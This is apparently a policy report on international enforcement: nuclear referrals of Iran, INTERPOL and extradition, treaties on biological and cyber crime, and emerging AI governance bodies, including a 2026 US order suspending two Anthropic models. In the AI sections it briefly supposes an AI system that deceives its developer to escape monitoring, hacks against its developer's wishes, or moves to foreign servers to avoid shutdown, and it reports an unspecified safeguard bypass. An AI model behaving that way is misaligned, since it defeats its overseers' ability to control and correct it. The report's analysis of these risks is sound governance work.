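France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the referral. They told the Board that it had to report non-compliance and had already put off doing so in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) records their view that waiting had brought no improvement. In a second statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they called the referral a "procedural step". They also cited the agency's view that no technical or safety reason prevented inspectors from visiting the bombed sites.

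Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". The war was still going on in the week of the vote, when American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

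The sponsors have the better legal argument. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Board "shall" report any non-compliance it finds. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board "may" report its other finding, that the agency could not rule out diversion, but does not have to. The sponsors weakened their case by treating the non-compliance report as mandatory and yet postponing it for over a year, but the delay did not remove the Statute's requirement to report.

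Iran's practical objection is stronger, because one of the governments demanding inspections was also bombing the country. But it does not explain why Iran could not give the agency a written account of its uranium, although Iran might fear that its enemies would use one to choose targets. The war also does not explain why Iran has failed since 2019 to account for the uranium traces.

### Since September 2026

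The day after the vote, Russia and China denied that the Council's committee on Iran sanctions was legitimate, which blocked the committee's work (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). A week later they vetoed the extension of the committee's expert panel. Russia again argued that the Council's mandate on Iran had lapsed in October 2025. Iran's ambassador had made the same argument in December 2025 (Global Issues, 2025, *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place*).

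The Council took up the referral on 27 October, 48 days after the Board's vote. Grossi urged Iran to let inspectors in without further delay, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Russia called the meeting unlawful and China criticised American policy, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. With both opposed, the Council could discuss the case but not order anything new.

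Inspectors visited the undamaged power station at Bushehr from 12 to 15 September, just after the referral. In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss wider inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks, but promised to resume them when conditions allowed. The agency still had no access to the bombed sites when the Board met on 19 November (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

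Before the first attacks, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium close to the grade used in weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the country's enriched uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The agency has not been able to check this. It also does not know exactly where at Isfahan Iran's newest enrichment plant is. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the 2025 bombing began.

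### Earlier referrals

VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to 2022, involving Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The Board can report a case to the Council without asking for punishment. It reported Romania and Libya mainly for the record, after their governments had disclosed past violations and begun to cooperate.

The Council's response to governments that did not cooperate has varied widely:

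| Referral | Votes of Russia and China on the Board | Response of the Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | Russia for, China against | Urged cooperation 40 days later, without penalties |
| North Korea, February 2003 | China for, Russia abstained | Met in April and took no action |
| Iran, February 2006 | Both for | Binding order within six months, sanctions within eleven |
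| Syria, June 2011 | Both against | Met in private and took no action |
| Iran, September 2026 | Both against | Met 48 days later, with no new order |

In 1992 North Korea admitted that it had separated a small amount of plutonium. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so more often than it said, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like hidden waste stores. When the agency asked to visit them, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Council asked it to reconsider. In 1994 American negotiators persuaded North Korea to freeze its plutonium programme, but the deal collapsed in 2002 and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. After the second referral, China wanted to leave the matter to talks. The Council first imposed sanctions on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

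Syria's case began in September 2007, when an Israeli air raid destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. Inspectors could visit only once, in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. They still found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the original building was very likely a nuclear reactor. Russia and China saw no reason for the Council to act over a building that no longer existed. Inspectors did not take samples at related sites until 2024, and in 2025 the agency reported finding uranium particles at one of them.

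The Iran case of 2006 is the only one in the table that led promptly to a binding order. The agency had investigated the exile group's claims for over three years, and the Board had found non-compliance in September 2005. Russia and China agreed to support a referral on condition that the Council take no action until March 2006. That July the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and in December it imposed sanctions, after Russia had won an exemption for the reactor it was building at Bushehr.

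### Agreement among the permanent members

The Council acted when all five permanent members were willing to allow it or at least abstain. The strength of the inspectors' evidence does not explain these results. In 1993, in one of its best pieces of detective work, the agency found laboratory evidence that contradicted North Korea's own declaration, and the Council responded with a request. In 2006 the agency had documented many breaches by Iran but had no proof of a weapons programme, and the Council issued an order. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, the United Kingdom told the Council that more than 60 agency reports had described Iran's recent nuclear escalation. Those reports did not change Russia's or China's position.

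Five referrals are a small sample, and 2026 differed from 2006 in other ways. A permanent member of the Security Council had since bombed Iran, which gave Russia and China a new argument. The old UN sanctions were already back in force, so a new resolution had less to add. The sanctions had returned through the "snapback" after Russia and China won only four of the nine votes they needed on 26 September 2025 to keep them lifted, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

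Good evidence probably makes agreement easier when a permanent member of the Security Council is undecided. Russia and China might well have refused to support the 2006 referral without three years of inspections behind it. But even when the Council agrees, a state may not comply. Iran ignored most of what the Council demanded between 2006 and 2010, and the number of centrifuges it had installed to enrich uranium rose from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

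One proposed remedy is for the Council to decide in advance what follows a finding of non-compliance. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* discusses such "generic resolutions", which would not affect countries that keep their commitments. A resolution could, for instance, require any country that the Board found in non-compliance to give inspectors wider access. This duty would have to apply automatically, because a permanent member could veto a second resolution. The permanent members would still have to agree to the first one, and they may be reluctant to give up the power to protect a future ally. They might find this easier than agreeing about Iran, since none of them would know whose ally would be affected first.

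### Is detection worth having without enforcement?

Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the 2026 referral "an exercise in futility" (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). Defenders of the agency reply that inspections are useful even when the Council does nothing, because they inform other governments and make cheating riskier.

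There is good evidence that the information is useful. Fischer and colleagues point out that reports to the agency's members and the General Assembly alert every country that it may need to react. Each can then refuse exports, freeze assets or watch its own companies more closely without waiting for the Council. The European Union cited the agency's findings when it banned imports of Iranian oil in 2012, even though no UN resolution required it. The pressure from such measures helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal.

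Inspections can also clear a state that is wrongly suspected. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and Iraq had not revived it. The United States and its allies still invaded 13 days later, but his report gave other Council members a sound reason not to approve the war.

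The evidence on deterrence is mixed. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its organised weapons work in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its secret facilities. This was a success for detection, since the Security Council had not yet become involved, but the United States had invaded Iraq that spring and Iran's leaders had reason to fear that they would be next. North Korea faced inspectors from the same agency and still built a bomb. Exposure seems to deter a government that expects some consequence, whether from the Council or from somebody else.

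A finding can also have consequences the agency does not want. Alvira cites reports that Israel timed its 2025 strikes to follow the Board's vote and used the finding to justify them. Israel must have planned the operation long before, so the vote probably did not cause it. But Iran blamed the agency and cut off its inspectors, and other governments may conclude that opening their sites to inspection helps an enemy find targets.

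Past inspections also become less useful once access ends. In June 2025 the agency could say how much highly enriched uranium Iran had declared and where it was. Since then Iran may have moved some of it, or left all of it under the rubble, as its foreign minister said. The agency still studies satellite images of the sites, but these cannot show how much uranium is inside a tunnel or a sealed container.

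## INTERPOL and police cooperation across borders

Nuclear inspectors deal with governments, but the man with the pathogen in country A is a criminal suspect. Country D would normally leave the case to its own police, who would probably contact INTERPOL, the International Criminal Police Organization. INTERPOL connects the police of 196 countries and can alert all of them on the day it approves a warning. But it cannot arrest the man, search his laboratory or order country A to do either.

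### A network of national police forces

INTERPOL grew out of a commission that police officers from several countries set up in Vienna in 1923, without a treaty. Its 1956 constitution tasks it with promoting "the widest possible mutual assistance" between criminal police, within the limits of each country's laws and in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. INTERPOL's *Legal documents* lists national sovereignty as one of the four principles governing its work.

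INTERPOL's General Secretariat in Lyon, France, runs its databases. Each member country has a National Central Bureau, usually a division of its national police, which exchanges information with Lyon and the other bureaus over a secure network. *FAQs about INTERPOL*, a guide from the human rights group Fair Trials, explains that INTERPOL has no power to arrest anyone or to investigate or prosecute crimes, though it occasionally sends teams to help national police. INTERPOL also leaves it to the courts to weigh the evidence against a suspect, according to its *Repository of Practice* (2024), a guide to its past decisions.

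### How an alert travels

D's police would start with their own National Central Bureau. The data rules of INTERPOL (2023) require the bureau to make sure that its information is sound and lawful before it requests a notice, the formal alert that goes to every member. A task force of lawyers, police officers and other specialists in Lyon then reviews the request. The Secretariat must publish an acceptable notice "as soon as possible", but the rules set no deadline. Every bureau is informed of a notice on the day it is published, and must pass it to the relevant authorities in its country and send back any useful information it has.

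A's bureau would receive the notice too, because a country that requests one must let every other bureau read it. If D suspects A's government, it can instead send a "diffusion", an alert that goes straight from D's bureau to the countries it chooses. D could then warn B, which can hold up the shipment, and C, which can secure the servers, without telling A. A diffusion may also be faster, since Fair Trials understands that INTERPOL checks these alerts after the sender has circulated them. But only A's police can arrest the man, and they would not receive the alert.

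A company or an AI system cannot request a notice. It can write to the Secretariat, which may record information from private sources if it is relevant to police work and the Secretariat has assessed its quality. The Secretariat must tell police where the information came from, and no police force may use the tip as its only basis for coercive measures such as an arrest. A's police would therefore need their own evidence before they could break down the man's door. INTERPOL's definition of a notice also allows the Secretariat to issue one on its own initiative, so a private warning could in principle reach every member without a request from any government.

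### Red notices and orange notices

INTERPOL issues red notices to ask police worldwide to find a wanted person and hold them for extradition, and orange notices to warn of a serious and imminent threat to public safety. INTERPOL's *About Notices* lists events, people, objects and processes among the possible threats. In December 2020, INTERPOL used an orange notice to warn its members that criminals might steal or counterfeit COVID-19 vaccines.

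| | Red notice | Orange notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask for one | A National Central Bureau, or an international body that can investigate and prosecute crimes | A National Central Bureau or an international body |
| What the request must contain | The suspect's identity, the charge, the facts and a valid arrest warrant | Reliable evidence of an urgent danger of international concern |
| Limits on the offence | A serious ordinary crime with a possible sentence of at least two years | No charge needed |
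| What the receiving country must do | Pass it on; national law decides whether police may arrest | Pass it on; national law decides what police may do |

Article 93 of the data rules sets the conditions for an orange notice, and Mondaq's *What are the types of INTERPOL Notices* summarises them. An orange notice suits a plot still in preparation, because D may not yet know the man's name or have enough evidence to charge him. A red notice comes later and requires D to give an assurance that it will seek his extradition if he is arrested.

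Neither notice gives police new powers. INTERPOL's *Red Notices* stresses that a red notice is not an arrest warrant and that each country decides its legal value. Some countries automatically arrest anyone named in one. American police cannot do so without a warrant under American law. If A had a similar rule, its prosecutors would have to persuade a judge before its police could detain the man.

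### Article 3 and the state laboratory

Article 3 of INTERPOL's constitution forbids it "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". Because of this rule, enemy governments can still help each other find murderers. When a case mixes ordinary crime with politics, INTERPOL considers which predominates. A plan to kill thousands of people with a disease is predominantly an ordinary crime, even if the planner has a political cause, so Article 3 would probably not protect the man in A if he worked alone.

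It could well protect him if he worked in a military laboratory. The *Repository of Practice* describes several comparable cases without naming the countries. In one, a country sought the arrest of hackers who had allegedly tried to undermine an election for its head of state. INTERPOL rejected the request because the country had officially accused the hackers of working for another member state. In another, two managers had exported dual-use (civilian and military) goods without a licence. One of the buyers was under sanctions over work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. INTERPOL again refused, because that buyer had close ties to its government and there was no international consensus on the sanctions.

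In one case, a government asked for the arrest of foreign soldiers on charges of war crimes and homicide, and the soldiers' own country protested. Under a policy that INTERPOL's members adopted in 2010, that protest was enough to keep the war crimes charge out of its databases. INTERPOL also excluded the homicide charge, because it arose from a military attack during an armed conflict.

D would therefore have a poor chance of getting an alert about A's military scientists through INTERPOL. It might do better if it accused one named person of an ordinary crime and did not mention A's government, but the task force also considers information from other members and public sources. A finding by the Security Council would help more. INTERPOL can issue special notices for people under UN sanctions, which are harder to dismiss as a quarrel between two countries. But a permanent member that wanted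 to protect A could veto the sanctions.

The main argument for Article 3 is that INTERPOL depends on voluntary cooperation. If it took sides between governments, some members would stop answering its messages, including those about ordinary murder cases. The rule's drawbacks arise mostly in cases where the territorial state is itself the suspect.

### Abuse of notices

Governments have used INTERPOL to pursue critics who have fled abroad. In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer, when he arrived in Bangkok. Bahrain had obtained a red notice against him, although Australia had recognised him as a refugee and INTERPOL's policy protects refugees from the countries they have fled. INTERPOL cancelled the notice about a week after the arrest, but Thailand held him until February 2019.

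INTERPOL has tightened its checks over the past decade. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, 2017) welcomed several recent improvements, including a task force that reviews red notices before publication. Since March 2022 Russia has had to send its diffusions to INTERPOL's headquarters in Lyon for checking instead of directly to other countries. In 2025 a Bosnian court sought a red notice for the Bosnian Serb leader Milorad Dodik, who had gone abroad despite a warrant for allegedly attacking the constitutional order. INTERPOL did not issue one. According to Red Notice Law Journal's *Bosnia, INTERPOL and politically motivated Red Notices* (2026), the Serbian interior minister's office said that INTERPOL had considered a Serbian protest. The case also shows how a friendly government can help a suspect, whether or not the charge has merit.

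People can challenge a notice before an independent body, the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF). The International Bar Association complains that applicants cannot testify or appeal, and sometimes wait years for a decision. INTERPOL's members amended the commission's statute and the data rules in November 2025, but *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) describes the changes to the data rules as minor. *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (ECBA, 2026), a report by European defence lawyers, calls for further reform.

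A government could also use the same tools to hide a weapons programme. If a scientist fled country A with evidence of such a programme, A could accuse her of stealing dangerous samples and ask every other country to arrest her. Checks that delay urgent warnings therefore also protect some of the people most likely to send them.

### Preparing police for a biological attack

INTERPOL began a programme on bioterrorism after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. More than 500 delegates attended its first world conference on the subject, in Lyon in March 2005. Since then, its specialists have trained police, customs officers and health officials, run exercises and written guidance on preparing for an attack. It has also worked with the UN's food agency and the World Organisation for Animal Health to counter attacks on livestock and crops.

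Much of this training brings police and doctors together, because their priorities can conflict. Doctors want to treat patients and clean up quickly, while detectives want to preserve evidence and question witnesses. Detectives who do not recognise the danger may also infect themselves. This help is most useful where A is willing to act but lacks skills. Its value is hard to measure because very few countries have had to respond to a biological attack.

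### Sharing a tip and making an arrest

Police and intelligence services can usually warn their foreign colleagues of a danger without any formal procedure. In June 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made the poison ricin for an Islamist attack. A foreign intelligence service had noticed his online purchases and warned Germany. His conduct was already a crime under German law, so the police needed only the information. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2020.

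The formalities begin when D wants A to hand over a person or evidence. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a serious crime in both countries, even if their laws call it by different names. Murder and preparing a biological weapon meet this test in most countries, but developing a dangerous AI system often would not, because few countries have made it a crime.

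Even where both countries treat the conduct as a crime, A may refuse extradition. Many countries will not hand over their own citizens, people accused of political offences, or anyone who might face torture or execution. In November 2006 the former Russian intelligence officer Alexander Litvinenko was fatally poisoned in London with polonium, a radioactive element. In May 2007 British prosecutors decided to charge Andrei Lugovoi, a Russian, with his murder. Russia refused to extradite Lugovoi that July because its constitution forbids handing over citizens. He won a seat in the Russian parliament in December. A British inquiry concluded in 2016 that Lugovoi and another man had killed Litvinenko, probably on behalf of Russia's security service.

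Countries that trust each other's courts can hand over suspects much faster. Under the European arrest warrant, which replaced extradition within the European Union in 2004, surrender in 2019 took an average of about 17 days after arrest if the suspect agreed and 56 if they did not. The older procedure had taken about a year. Other cases can take far longer. The United States asked Britain for the preacher Abu Hamza in 2004 and received him in 2012. Such a delay matters less for prevention if the suspect is in custody throughout.

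Waiting for evidence can do more harm, since D may need it to find out whom to arrest. To get records from a company in C, D's prosecutors normally use mutual legal assistance, which means sending a formal request to C's justice ministry. The ministry's lawyers check the request against C's law and may have to ask a court for an order. C's police then collect the records, and the ministry sends them to D. An expert group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. In 2014, a committee of the countries in the main cybercrime treaty found that waits of 6 to 24 months appeared to be normal, and that investigators abandoned many requests.

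These figures are old, but demand has probably not fallen. The European Commission (2025) cites a survey in which investigators already needed electronic evidence in at least 85% of criminal investigations in 2018, and adds that at least 55% of investigations involve a cross-border request for it. The European Union has since adopted a regulation that is due to apply from August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. D could not rely on these deadlines if C were outside the EU.

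### Treaties on biological attacks by private groups

The International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1997, covers biological attacks as well as explosions. The convention makes it a crime to deliver or set off a "lethal device" in a public place, transport system, government building or similar site with intent to kill or cause serious injury. Such devices include those that can kill by releasing biological agents or toxins. About 170 states have joined.

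If country A is one of them, it must make these attacks a crime with appropriately severe penalties. When it finds a suspect on its territory, it must either extradite him or pass the case to its own prosecutors, and it cannot refuse extradition merely because he had a political motive. Article 15 of the Convention also requires members to take all practicable measures to prevent and counter preparations on their territory for attacks at home or abroad. Country D could cite this duty when asking A's police to investigate, which would put it in a stronger position than if it were asking for a favour.

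But although the crime includes an attempt, or helping with one, growing a pathogen in a private room may not yet count as an attempt. The 2005 treaty on nuclear terrorism goes further by making it a crime merely to possess radioactive material with intent to kill. No treaty in force has an equally general rule for pathogens, although Resolution 1540 requires states to ban their possession as weapons in national law. Two treaties, one on ships from 2005 and one on aircraft from 2010, also make it a crime to transport biological weapons.

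The 1997 Convention also excludes the actions of armed forces during an armed conflict, and what a state's military does in its official duties, to the extent that other international law covers it. A scientist in A's military laboratory could argue that the Convention did not apply to him.

### The Harvard Sussex draft

The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group founded by the American biologist Matthew Meselson and the British weapons scholar Julian Perry Robinson, published a draft treaty to fill both gaps in 1998 and revised it in 2001. The treaty would make it an international crime to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use biological or chemical weapons. Ordering or helping with such work, or threatening to use such a weapon, would also be a crime.

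The draft would apply to anyone, including government officials and soldiers, and following orders would be no defence. Any member that found a suspect on its territory would have to prosecute or extradite him, even if he was a foreigner and had done all the work abroad. D could therefore charge the head of A's military laboratory, and so could any other member he visited. He would be safe only in A and in countries outside the treaty.

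The model for this was the UN's 1984 convention against torture. In October 1998 British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London at Spain's request. Britain's highest court ruled the following March that he had no immunity from extradition for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the convention. Britain sent him home in 2000 because of his health, but the case showed other former leaders that they now risked arrest abroad.

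Supporters argue that the draft would deter individuals whom sanctions on a country barely affect. A scientist might refuse to join a weapons programme if it meant never attending a conference abroad again. The draft would also avoid the consensus rule that has stalled reform of the Biological Weapons Convention, because willing governments could adopt it separately.

The main difficulty is evidence, because the draft treaty creates no inspectors and prosecutors would have to prove that a laboratory's work had no protective or other peaceful purpose. They could also use the treaty against honest defence researchers, such as those who ran the secret American germ factory in Nevada. Pinochet was arrested more than eight years after he left power, so the threat of prosecution may do little while a programme is still under way. The British government suggested in 2002 that such a treaty might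 strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, but governments have never negotiated one.

### Data and AI systems on foreign servers

The man's plans are on servers in country C, where he or the company that runs them could delete the files long before a formal request arrived. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, is meant to prevent this. Its Article 35 requires each member to keep a contact point open at all hours to help with investigations. These contact points can help with electronic evidence of any crime, so D could use them even though growing a pathogen is not a computer offence. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) listed 82 members in June.

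D's contact point would ask C's to have the files preserved. The company must then keep them for at least 60 days, which gives D time to send a formal request. C's officials can also give technical advice, collect evidence and help locate a suspect, as Eurojust's *24/7 Points of Contact Under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* explains, but only as far as C's law allows. D doesn't have to go through C's government if someone with lawful authority over the data agrees to hand it over.

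The contact points answer quickly. In a test on 19 February 2024, 38 of 68 countries replied within an hour and 62 within a day, according to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points*. The slowest took up to 30 hours. The test measured only replies, not how long a country would take to find and secure the right files. Preserved files stay with the company until C's authorities approve their release.

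A newer agreement, the Convention's Second Protocol, would speed up that last step. It has a procedure for emergencies in which someone's life or safety is at risk, and would let police ask a foreign provider directly for a subscriber's identity. It needs five ratifications to take effect and had four by June 2026, from Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia. Another 48 countries had signed but not ratified it.

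The UN has its own Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and countries began signing in Hanoi in October 2025. It would create a second round-the-clock network and takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification (Gulf Today, *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime*, 2025). By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories but only three ratifications (Propp, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, 2026), from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). Russia, which first proposed the treaty, planned to submit it to parliament, with reservations, by the end of 2026 (Meduza, *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*).

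Even if the UN treaty takes effect, it may not connect the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI companies. China has signed it, but the United States has not. The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention, which China has not joined. For now, American police who wanted records from a Chinese data centre would have to rely on the two countries' legal assistance agreement or on informal contacts.

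The UN treaty would require cooperation only on serious crimes, which it defines as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years (Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*). A biological plot would easily qualify. A dangerous AI system is harder to cover, because both treaties deal with crimes that people commit intentionally. They would cover someone who ordered an AI system to break into a hospital's computers, but if the system did so against its developer's wishes, prosecutors might not find anyone who had committed the crime of hacking.

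Some governments want to add new AI offences through a protocol to the UN cybercrime treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to outlaw the deliberate spread of false information using AI, and a broader Russian proposal that includes the criminal use of AI. As described there, neither proposal is aimed at developers who build a system they cannot control. The European Union wants evidence of a gap in the law before anyone adds offences, and Britain has proposed a similar test. Propp warns that a UN meeting on the protocol in January 2027 could help Russia promote state control of information.

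### The Emotet takedown

Police can shut down computers in several countries at once if each government is willing. Emotet was a network of infected computers whose operators sold other criminals access to them. According to the US Justice Department, it infected more than 1.6 million machines between April 2020 and January 2021. In late January 2021, police from Canada, France, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States took control of it in a joint operation.

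German police had been investigating the Emotet malware since August 2018. They traced its servers from one country to the next and asked foreign colleagues for help. Two European agencies coordinated the work: Europol, which supports police, and Eurojust, which supports prosecutors. Dutch police found two of the three main servers in the Netherlands, and Ukrainian police searched the homes of suspected operators. Each force acted in its own country under that country's law, and none needed an order from an international body.

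The police then redirected infected computers to servers that the police controlled, so the criminals could no longer send them instructions. German police also distributed an update that removed Emotet from them on 25 April 2021. The update reached computers in countries that had taken no part in the operation, and some lawyers questioned whether the police had the power to alter those computers.

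The Emotet operation is good evidence that police can act together at an agreed moment, which would matter if an AI system could move to a server in another country as soon as its first server was shut down. It is weaker evidence that they could do so in an emergency, because the preparation took about two years. They might move faster against a threat to many lives, but they would still have to find every important server, and one unwilling government could leave part of the system running. Emotet also reappeared in November 2021, less than ten months after police seized its servers.

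## International bodies for AI: what exists and what has been proposed

Police could take over Emotet because running it was a crime. Building an AI system that its developer may be unable to control is usually legal. Suppose an engineer in country A tells country D that her employer is training such a system, and A's government wants the work to continue. D could go to the Security Council, but a permanent member might veto any action. No other international body has the authority to inspect or shut down the system in A if A objects. By the end of 2026, governments had set up several bodies that discuss AI, test it or collect reports about it, and researchers and politicians had proposed stronger ones.

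### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and researchers. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both to civilian uses of AI. The panel assesses existing research and publishes one "non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with shorter briefs on particular subjects.

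The engineer could write to the panel, whose members may consult outside experts informally. But the panel has no mandate to investigate a company, demand its documents or order it to stop. At best, her evidence might inform a report months later.

The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel argued that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Its chairs still declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the panel's scientific work. This may help the panel keep the trust of rival governments, but it leaves every decision to them.

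The first Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the consultations beforehand, governments' top priority was building up their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet decided whether it will continue after that.

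China is building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to innovate together, a purpose very different from an inspectorate's.

### National institutes and the Council of Europe convention

Many of the people best able to test an alarming AI system work for national institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart examine advanced models under agreements with the companies that make them. In 2024 nine countries and the European Union, but not China, formed a network of such institutes, which compares methods and runs joint tests.

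If the engineer wrote to the British institute, its staff could assess her evidence, tell their ministers and alert colleagues abroad. They could examine the system itself only if her employer or A's government let them. Access is uncertain even between allies. The United States has not published its framework for government access to advanced models, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) says it is unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

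The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed on the first day. Members must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must set up their own oversight. They report to a conference of the members, which can discuss problems and help settle disputes but has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. The treaty also excludes national defence and lets members exempt work that protects their national security. D could raise the matter only if both countries had joined, and A could reply that the project concerned its security.

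### Incident reports in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require AI developers to report certain incidents to the authorities. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, measures a model's size by the number of computing operations used to train it.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
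| What they must report | Serious incidents, chiefly ones that harm people, property, essential services or basic rights | A short list, including injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
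| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's emergency services office; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| What can follow | The Commission can demand access to the model, restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the provider | The office can inform other state and federal authorities; a large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million |

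The AI Act comes closest to international enforcement. The EU's 27 members gave the Commission its powers in advance, so no single government can protect a company by vetoing enforcement. But these powers cover only the EU market. If A were outside the EU, the Commission could make the engineer's employer withdraw a model from sale in France, but could not enter a data centre in A or halt training there.

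California's emergency office must also accept reports from members of the public. The engineer could use this channel if SB 53 covered her employer. An AI system is probably not a member of the public, so a person or company would have to send a warning on its behalf.

Neither law would clearly require a report if the man with the pathogen asked an AI system for help and it refused. Legislators wrote both laws mainly for cases in which an AI system fails or causes harm, and here the system would have worked as intended.

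### The withdrawal of two American models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

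The government had learned, reportedly from Amazon, of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details. The company said the technique it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

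Tech Policy Press reported that the department later let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the department lifted the controls on 30 June and both models returned the next day.

The American government had done in one evening what no international body has the power to do. It could give the order because Anthropic, an American company, is subject to American law, but the order affected users all over the world. If A were the United States, it could protect people in D from a dangerous AI service or cut them off from a useful one, and D would have no vote on either.

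The order cut off people who used the models over the internet, but Anthropic still had both models on its servers. A government could not recall a model this way if people had already downloaded copies.

The law behind the order was also unsettled. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on export rules that let it require a licence by letter, without public consultation. The government had never before enforced such rules to control access to an AI model, and it is unclear whether using a model from abroad counts as an export. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented. The government could move fast partly because it did not have to publish its evidence or hear the company first. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. An international body would also have to choose between acting quickly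 and hearing both sides.

A government may also choose not to use such a power, which is the difficulty in the engineer's case. Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary access to new models for up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any compulsory licence.

### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others have suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for an international AI agency. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes several IAEA functions that a new agency could copy, including safety standards, inspections and help in emergencies. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre passes on urgent news and takes countries' requests for assistance. A similar centre for AI could receive warnings even if governments never agreed on inspections.

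Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, thinks such an agency would need access to the largest data centres and to records of who buys the chips, so that it could check how companies train and run their most powerful systems. He thinks it would also need rival governments to trust its expertise and neutrality.

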